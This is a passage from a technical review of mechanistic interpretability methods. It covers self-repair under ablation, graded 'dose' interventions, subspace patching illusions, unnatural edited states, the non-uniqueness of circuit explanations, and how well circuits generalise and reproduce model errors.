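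A researcher can also compare each node's activations in the full model with those in the pruned one. This requires no new search and would have revealed the changed nodes in Drori's circuits. Looking for missing nodes is harder. Drori ranked nodes by how much deleting each one raised the loss, and every circuit examined left out most of the top 20. But many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and may only have kept other activations in their normal range. Their absence doesn't show that a circuit has the wrong algorithm, though it may show that the circuit can't run without support from the rest of the network.

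## When other parts of the network respond to the edit

Drori's pruned circuits worked partly because pruning changed what the remaining nodes did. Much smaller edits can have similar side effects, because every later component runs on the altered values. Later components may compensate for part of a deletion, making an important component look unimportant. An edit can also open a route to the output that the network never uses on normal inputs, making an irrelevant component look important.

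### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit, excluding any influence it has through later components. McGrath and colleagues calculate this by passing the component's output straight to the unembedding, with the normalisation divisor fixed at its original value. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher deletes the component and lets everything after it run as usual.

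Deleting a component removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later components, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. If it is smaller, something later in the network has offset part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

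where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the deleted component's direct effect. Suppose an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 is gone and the logit has fallen by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues first noticed this behaviour in the IOI circuit, where backup heads take over from deleted name movers. The negative name movers also reduced the logit for "Mary" by less after the deletion.

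McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that require a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resampled one layer's output at a time. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. In one example, deleting attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads.

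By contrast, many of the later MLPs lowered the predicted token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the deletion. DeepMind trained the model without dropout, so the compensation can't have come from training with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed it, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's original effect, in which case deleting the head improved the prediction.

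Some of the repair came from normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final divisors before and after the deletion, and nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect might account for 30 per cent of self-repair. Small groups of MLP neurons that normally subtract what the head adds accounted for another part. Different prompts involved different neurons, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

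### Backup or counterweight

A component that always works against another would produce the same measurement as a true "backup", which becomes active only when the other fails. Suppose a component $P$ normally adds 1 to the score. In one network, a counterweight $N = -0.5P$ always cancels half of this. In another, a backup $K = \max(0,\, 0.5 - P)$ stays at zero until $P$ falls below 0.5. Setting $P$ to zero lowers the score by 0.5 in both networks.

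| Value of $P$ | Counterweight $N$ | Score $P + N$ | Backup $K$ | Score $P + K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting $P$ to zero lowers the score by only 0.5 in both networks. The direct effect of $P$ is 1, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.5. Setting $P$ to 0.5 distinguishes the networks, because the counterweight then makes half of its full change while the backup does not change.

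Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that what looks like self-repair is the release of counterweights that were already active in the intact model.

### The dose axis

In their main task, a model classifies a statement as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in only one detail. The score is the margin between the logits for the correct verdict and those for the wrong one. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and kept only pairs that the model classified correctly.

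In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and $-1$ gives it the partner's value.

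Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$. In the toy network from earlier sections, $A$ is 3 on one input and 1 on the other, so the common ablations give these doses:

| Value of $A$ | Dose on input 3 | Dose on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +1 | +1 |
| Mean (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped with the other input | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation therefore doubles the signal on inputs 1 and 3, but reverses it only on input 3. The dose also depends on how far apart the two activations are. If they were 2.2 and 1.8, setting the first to zero would be a dose of −10. Researchers who use a fixed replacement value give different inputs different doses without choosing them, which could account for some of the noise in earlier measurements.

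### Measuring a response inside the edited network

To see how a later unit $r$ responds to the core, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose $\lambda$ and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core also at dose $\lambda$, which puts it equally far from the midpoint on the other side. Record the activation of $r$.
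3. Run the original statement again with the core at dose $\lambda$, but give $r$ the activation from the partner run.
4. Subtract the new margin from the margin in step 1.

The result, $E_r(\lambda)$, is positive if $r$ supports the correct verdict and negative if $r$ opposes it. Since the core has the same dose in both runs of the original statement, the difference between them comes from $r$ and whatever depends on it. $E_r(\lambda)$ is a total effect, so it also captures units that act through later components.

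If $r$ switches on after damage, $E_r$ should stay flat until the core's signal is weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead propose a straight line for doses between $-1$ and $+1$:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and the gain $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay, which reinforces the core.

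Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. The contribution is $-1.5$ in the intact model, $0.5$ at dose 0, and $2.5$ at dose $-1$. If we compared only the intact model with the swap, $r$ would seem to change from an opponent to a strong supporter, even though its gain $\gamma_r$ is constant. One neuron's contribution in Gemma rose from $-2.1$ to $+3.9$ as the dose fell.

### How well the line fits

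Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which units to test, taking those that most strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The core could reach 81 of them. They fitted the line at doses $+1$, 0 and $-1$, with one gain per unit and separate intercepts for true and false statements.

The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. The fitted lines predicted the results at held-out doses of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The typical error was 9 per cent of a unit's range of responses.

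They repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups. The negative name mover 10.7 had the largest gain, at $-0.89$, compared with $-0.13$ for the next head. Two heads hardly responded. The response of the last head, 11.10, was curved, but it became nearly straight when they controlled 10.7 together with the core. This suggests that 11.10 responds to the core largely through 10.7.

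These components responded to partial changes in the core, roughly in proportion, which weakens the idea that they stay inactive until the network is damaged. A head with a negative gain can still raise the right answer's score overall. Head 10.0, a name mover, normally raises the score of "Mary", but its gain is negative because it raises that score more when the core's signal is weaker.

The evidence for a straight line is less conclusive than the high $R^2$ suggests. The extra doses lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted them equally well. The fits also use averages over many prompts, which could rise smoothly even if a unit switched on at a different dose for each prompt. Plotting each prompt's response separately would help to show whether this happened.

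The IOI result is also somewhat fragile. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the reachable heads no longer follow the law, and a head that the core can't reach appears to follow it. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to units with recognisable truth words. The responses level off beyond a dose of $-1$, so the law doesn't cover the large doses that zero ablation often gives.

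Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda suggested. The figures aren't directly comparable, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it often does.

### Checking for compensation

A researcher can detect compensation by recording the direct effect of every later component before and after the deletion. They can measure how much it matters by repeating the deletion with all later components frozen at their original outputs and comparing the two scores. Partial edits, which set the deleted component's output between its original and fully edited values, help show whether the response is gradual or sudden.

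A disagreement between patching and deletion doesn't establish compensation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two can disagree even in a model where no component responds to any other. Suppose the score is the sum of two components, and its sign decides the answer. Each component contributes $-1$ on one input and $+3$ on the other. Patching one component from the second input into the first changes the score from $-2$ to $+2$ and reverses the answer. Setting that component to zero only raises the score to $-1$, so the answer stays the same. The other component contributes $-1$ throughout, so it isn't compensating. The results differ because patching changes the score by the difference between the component's two values, while deletion changes it by the size of just one of them.

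### The subspace patching illusion

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. Patching a single direction within a component can cause the opposite error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero on every input. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone therefore does not change the output.

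Now suppose we patch the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected unit $h_1$ with the dormant unit $h_2$, from input 3 into input 1. The hidden states are $(3, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and their components along $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ and produces the state $(2, 1, 1)$. The output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as patching $h_3$ would give. The difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs has activated $h_2$, and a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that $v$ carries the input.

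The hidden layer of a transformer MLP has many directions that don't affect the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs a vector with only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in the IOI task, where earlier heads send the name movers the position of the name to avoid, which is one of the two in the first clause. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a direction whose swap changes the output in the hypothesized way. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the IOI circuit, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch shifted the logit difference towards the wrong name, as a share of the original difference.

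| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% |
| The residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% |

Patching one direction inside the MLP had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly favored the right name. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. They recommend splitting directions this way as a check. If a direction carries the signal, patching only the part connected to the output should have almost the same effect.

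Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network shows why the definition is disputable. One can also describe its hidden layer with three other perpendicular directions: $v$, $(-1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_3$. Their contributions to the output are $x$, $-x$ and $x$. In this description, $v$ does carry the input, and the other two directions cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy example. They argue that in a transformer, an equivalent redescription would have to mix different components, and that it is implausible for MLPs throughout a network to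 contain signals that cancel perfectly.

Patching the whole layer can't settle the dispute, because signals that cancel each other out would also have no net effect. But a successful patch along one direction isn't enough evidence to claim that the MLP sends the position to the name movers.

### Unnatural states, harmless and harmful

The patched state $(2, 1, 1)$ never occurs in the unedited toy network. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that many interventions produce such states. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. They also compared natural and edited states in trained models for three methods: adding the mean difference between two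 classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. With all three, the edited states differed more from the natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

An unnatural state is often harmless. For example, if a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $u$ with $Wu = 0$, then $W(h + u) = Wh$, so the layer's output doesn't change. Whether an unnatural state matters also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that never reaches the final output can still mislead someone who studies an intermediate layer.

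The harmful case is one in which the edit activates a route that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network chooses class A if the sum of the three is positive and class B otherwise. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

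| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits give the expected answer, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural state. Checking which units are active would reveal this.

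Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the edited state to the nearest blend of natural class A states. The first edited state then becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, $u_3$ falls to zero, and the network no longer outputs A. However, this new state is the average of the two natural class A states, so the network can fail to classify a state as A even when it is blended only from natural A states. The silent unit is therefore clearer evidence than the failure after projection, which is weak by itself.

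An edit may also seem harmless on the prompts a researcher tests but change the answer on others. In an extended version of the same network, the edited state produces class A at some values of a context signal and a third class at higher values, including some that would not normally produce that class. Testing edits in several contexts can expose such effects, but researchers cannot test every context.

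### Planting a hidden route to test the checks

In a real model nobody knows which successful edits used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and the threshold $b$ is slightly higher than $u^\top x$ ever gets on the test prompts. The pathways are therefore silent on all these prompts, but an edit can activate them. By switching them off and repeating an edit, the researchers could see whether its success depended on them.

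The experiments involved about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". Some pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, while others kept every neuron within its range and produced only unusual combinations of activations.

One obvious check measures how far the edited state is from natural states at the site of the edit. Liu and Chen propose a check further downstream, which reruns the edit while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. A stricter version first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones. The table gives the probability that a success through a planted pathway gets a higher warning score than a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance.

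| Check | Neurons outside their range | Only combinations unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural states at the edit | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later layers towards natural activations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was often worse than chance at identifying genuine successes, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. The downstream checks are designed to detect neurons leaving their range and did so well, but they were unreliable for unusual combinations.

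Searching for a direction by gradient descent, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, makes the problem worse. When the researchers ran DAS on models with the more visible planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent. But when they also barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal, nearly all the remaining successes used planted pathways, even with the penalty.

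In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their range. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B with the main signal directions excluded, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended strongly on such neurons in one setting. These are only suspected cases, because the true mechanism is unknown and later components may compensate when the check limits a neuron's range. The low figure for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways the same test detected 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-route successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used unusual combinations.

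### The assumption that nothing else changes

A measured total effect is a valid measure of what the edit did, however later components respond. But treating it as the component's role in the intact network assumes that the rest of the network works as it did before the edit. This assumption can fail because later components perform the same operations on different inputs, so they may contribute different amounts or use routes that are normally inactive.

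Khemais states a version of this assumption explicitly and shows where it fails within a single layer. If an MLP reads the residual stream after the attention heads in its layer have written to it, deleting a head also changes what the MLP adds. Deleting only the MLP has no such side effect within the layer. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, predictions that ignored this interaction were generally worse where the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of $-0.83$ over 39 deletions. No clear cut-off in the size of the interaction separated safe deletions from unsafe ones, although the first 14 had seemed to divide cleanly.

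## From a causal effect to a claim about meaning

Even if an edit works as intended, with no compensation and no hidden route, it may not show what the edited part means. Researchers often go beyond saying that a part changes the output and say that a head copies names, or that a direction represents a position in the sentence. Such claims about a part's role in a procedure or the content it carries need more evidence than a claim that the part has an effect.

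In the toy network, where $B = \max(0, A-2)$ and $Y = A + 2B$, setting $B$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 3 on input 3. This is enough to show that $B$ affects the output. Claiming that $B$ has the role of boosting the output for large inputs also requires showing that $B$ gets its information from $A$ and passes it to $Y$, which requires cutting edges. A researcher might further claim that $B$ stands for "the input exceeds 2". That claim is false, because inputs 3 and 4 both exceed 2, yet swapping $B$ between them changes the output. A researcher who tested only inputs 1 and 3 would not find this out.

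A part can also have an effect without carrying any content, like the nearly constant query in Gao and colleagues' sparse transformer.

### Inferring content from harmless swaps

An input swap graph is a way to look for a component's content without guessing it in advance. The researcher runs the model on each input $x$ with the component's activation from every other input $y$, and measures how much the output changes:

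$$w(x, y) = D\big(M(x),\; M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C = C(y)))\big).$$

Here $C$ is the component, $M$ the model's output and $D$ a measure of difference such as KL divergence. The inputs are the nodes of the graph, and an edge joins two inputs if the swap barely changes the output. Building this graph for 100 inputs takes about 10,000 runs. The researcher then looks for a feature that is constant within each group of connected inputs and differs between groups.

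Of the inputs 1 to 4, only 1 and 2 are interchangeable for $B$ in the toy network. This fits the claim that $B$ holds the amount by which the input exceeds 2.

If two inputs give a variable the same value, and the component holds nothing else that matters, swapping the component's value between them won't change the output. But an unchanged output doesn't show that the variable had the same value for both inputs. Suppose a program adds two numbers and reports only whether the sum is odd. A component that holds the sum will seem to hold only "odd" or "even", because swapping 3 for 5 never changes the answer. Similarly, if a program returns $a \times b$ and the component holds $b$, any value of $b$ can replace any other without changing the output when $a$ is 0. The inference is safer if the researcher compares the model's whole output distribution and the variable has only a few possible values.

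On IOI prompts with five possible names, the groups in the graph for head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover, closely matched the correct name. The head's queries formed two groups, which matched the order of the names. The S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the subject, had the same two groups, with partial subgroups for the subject's name. These results agreed with what Wang and colleagues had found by hand. But head 9.7, which they had labelled a backup name mover, grouped prompts by the subject's gender, a feature nobody had thought to test.

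The groups for head 9.9 were much less clear when the score was the logit difference, so the content a researcher infers can depend on the score. In larger models, most components had no clean groups. Patching name-moving heads in these models to copy a different name raised that name's probability, but even patching more than 10 per cent of all heads left it much less likely than the original answer had been.

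### Many explanations for one network

Swap graphs can suggest an interpretation of a component, but other interpretations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how many do, using networks small enough to test a very large number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

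They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when run without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. Working in the other direction, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where swaps had exactly the predicted effects. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

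The numbers are large partly because a neuron's values can often be divided in more than one way. If a neuron computes $a + b$ from two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

These counts depend on what Méloux and colleagues accept as an explanation. They didn't require the 85 circuits to be minimal, so some may be other circuits with useless parts added. They also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network can compute the same thing in two places, so both explanations could be true. They reply that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because this didn't single one out in their experiments.

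As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

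They also question whether an explanation has to be unique, since several may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. That defence is less helpful to someone who claims that a particular neuron is an OR gate, because calling it an AND gate is a different claim about the same neuron.

### Mappings that can match any algorithm

In causal abstraction, a researcher can use an invertible function, called the alignment map, to translate a layer's activations into new variables before swapping them.

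The definition puts no limit on how complicated this map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs;
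- at every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Under the second condition, a layer's state identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable that can be computed from the input. A flexible enough map can extract this value from the state. Under the third condition, the map can also produce a state after a swap that makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer. The map can thus perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

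In their experiments, however, they did learn such maps. They tested an algorithm for IOI with a single internal variable, the order of the names, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, swaps gave the predicted answer on 100 per cent of held-out prompts, even in models with random weights. The random models couldn't do the task, so the alignment can't show that they used the algorithm.

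One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose with the model's own performance. A test restricted to linear maps can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. Sutter and colleagues object that the restriction assumes networks encode information linearly, and evidence of exceptions is growing. If researchers allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

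Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a layer stores three numbers, $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and the next layer adds them. To test the claim that the first layer has already computed $x_1 + x_2$, a researcher rotates the coordinates so that one represents $x_1 + x_2$ and another $x_1 - x_2$, then replaces only the sum. On input $(1, 3, 5)$, replacing the sum of 4 with a sum of 9 from another input gives $(3.5, 5.5, 5)$. The output is 14, as predicted. But the rival claim that the first layer has computed $x_2 + x_3$ passes too. Replacing that sum of 8 with 11 gives $(1, 4.5, 6.5)$, and the output is 12, also as predicted. Both claims pass every such test, although the first layer has not added anything.

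*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a related problem, in which linear maps imitated a variable by combining causally unrelated features. In one task, the subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, since the network might encode a feature nonlinearly.

Philosophers have long worried, similarly, that almost any physical system could count as carrying out almost any computation if the mapping between them is flexible enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger version of this argument. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. Assigning variables to parts of the network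 is a separate step that needs its own justification.

Some questions about a network's procedure may not require naming its variables. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way without saying what that way is. They create variants of each model by editing components outside its circuit, then compare the models' internal representations. The score is 1 if a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model, and 0 if it always resembles its own variants more. On IOI, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the method depends on having found the right circuit, because otherwise the variants might not preserve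 the procedure.

### Other prompts and other tasks

A circuit that explains how a model does a task should be much the same across examples of the task, and deleting it should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units as the circuit. A unit belonged to the task circuit if it appeared in at least half of these 1,000 circuits.

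They used two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. "Reuse" in the table is the median share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is set to zero.

| Units | Search method | Reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
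|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, but deleting another task's circuit often did nearly as much damage as deleting the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Such components may be necessary for IOI only because they are necessary for almost everything, so deleting them can show that they affect IOI performance but not that they help find the right name.

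Neuron circuits were much more specific but shared few neurons across prompts. Part of this inconsistency may come from their size. Selecting ten per cent of the neurons gives more than 20,000 in every model, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for a grammar task, so many of the selected neurons may hardly matter. However, neurons were still reused far less than components at every circuit size Li and Subramani tried. In Gemma-2-2B, learned features behaved much like neurons.

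The circuit found also depended on the search method. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs shared only 23 per cent of the components found by either method, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent on average.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different parts can work the same way. In their main task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D … A B C", with the right token. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often tokens occurred in the training data, and added a mixed sample as a control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

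The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but edges found for one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Activations were also interchangeable between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and suggest that ACDC selects somewhat arbitrarily among redundant edges.

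A negative result like this could also mean that the tests were too weak. The study checked this by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The same procedure detected the difference between the rules in the six models where direct deletions had already confirmed it. The study can't rule out very small effects, or differences at the level of token positions or features inside a component.

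The scoring method can hide the problem. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge in the circuit. Doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's edges.

### Explaining wrong answers

If a circuit explains how a model chooses its answers, it should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, and they kept all of these errors and sampled 10,000 of the correct answers. With mean ablation, four circuits, including the one Wang and colleagues found by hand, matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The hand-found circuit matched 15.2 per cent of the errors, although its average logit difference was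 close to the model's.

Errors often come from close decisions, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. The difference in agreement shrank on some science questions but persisted for every IOI circuit they tested. Giving errors more weight during the ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

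They had more success restoring some of the heads that Wang and colleagues' circuit omits. They added 63 combinations of head and token position and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind never raised agreement on errors above 41.3 per cent, and a simple bias towards the subject's name raised it to only 20.4 per cent.

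Some errors came from the object in the sentence. The phrase "gave a bone to", for example, could lead the model to the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the same prompt with "snack" as the object. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the signal about which name to avoid, an effect that Wang and colleagues' account leaves out.

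A circuit that gives the right answer where the model fails can't explain the failure. But a circuit that reproduces the model's error may still have the wrong mechanism, as the result for a simple bias shows.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Causal claims about a network need assumptions that a high performance score does not test. *Position* audited the field in May 2026 and argues that researchers rarely state these assumptions. Its main sample was ten well-known papers, chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded all ten. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a performance score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part.

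A second sample of 30 papers gives weaker evidence. Two people coded the papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, which is unsurprising because such a section would normally be in the main text. Depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved, 19 or 26 papers counted as using a score in place of an argument about assumptions. The coders also agreed only modestly about which papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). According to the audit, its samples can't be used to measure how common the problem is.

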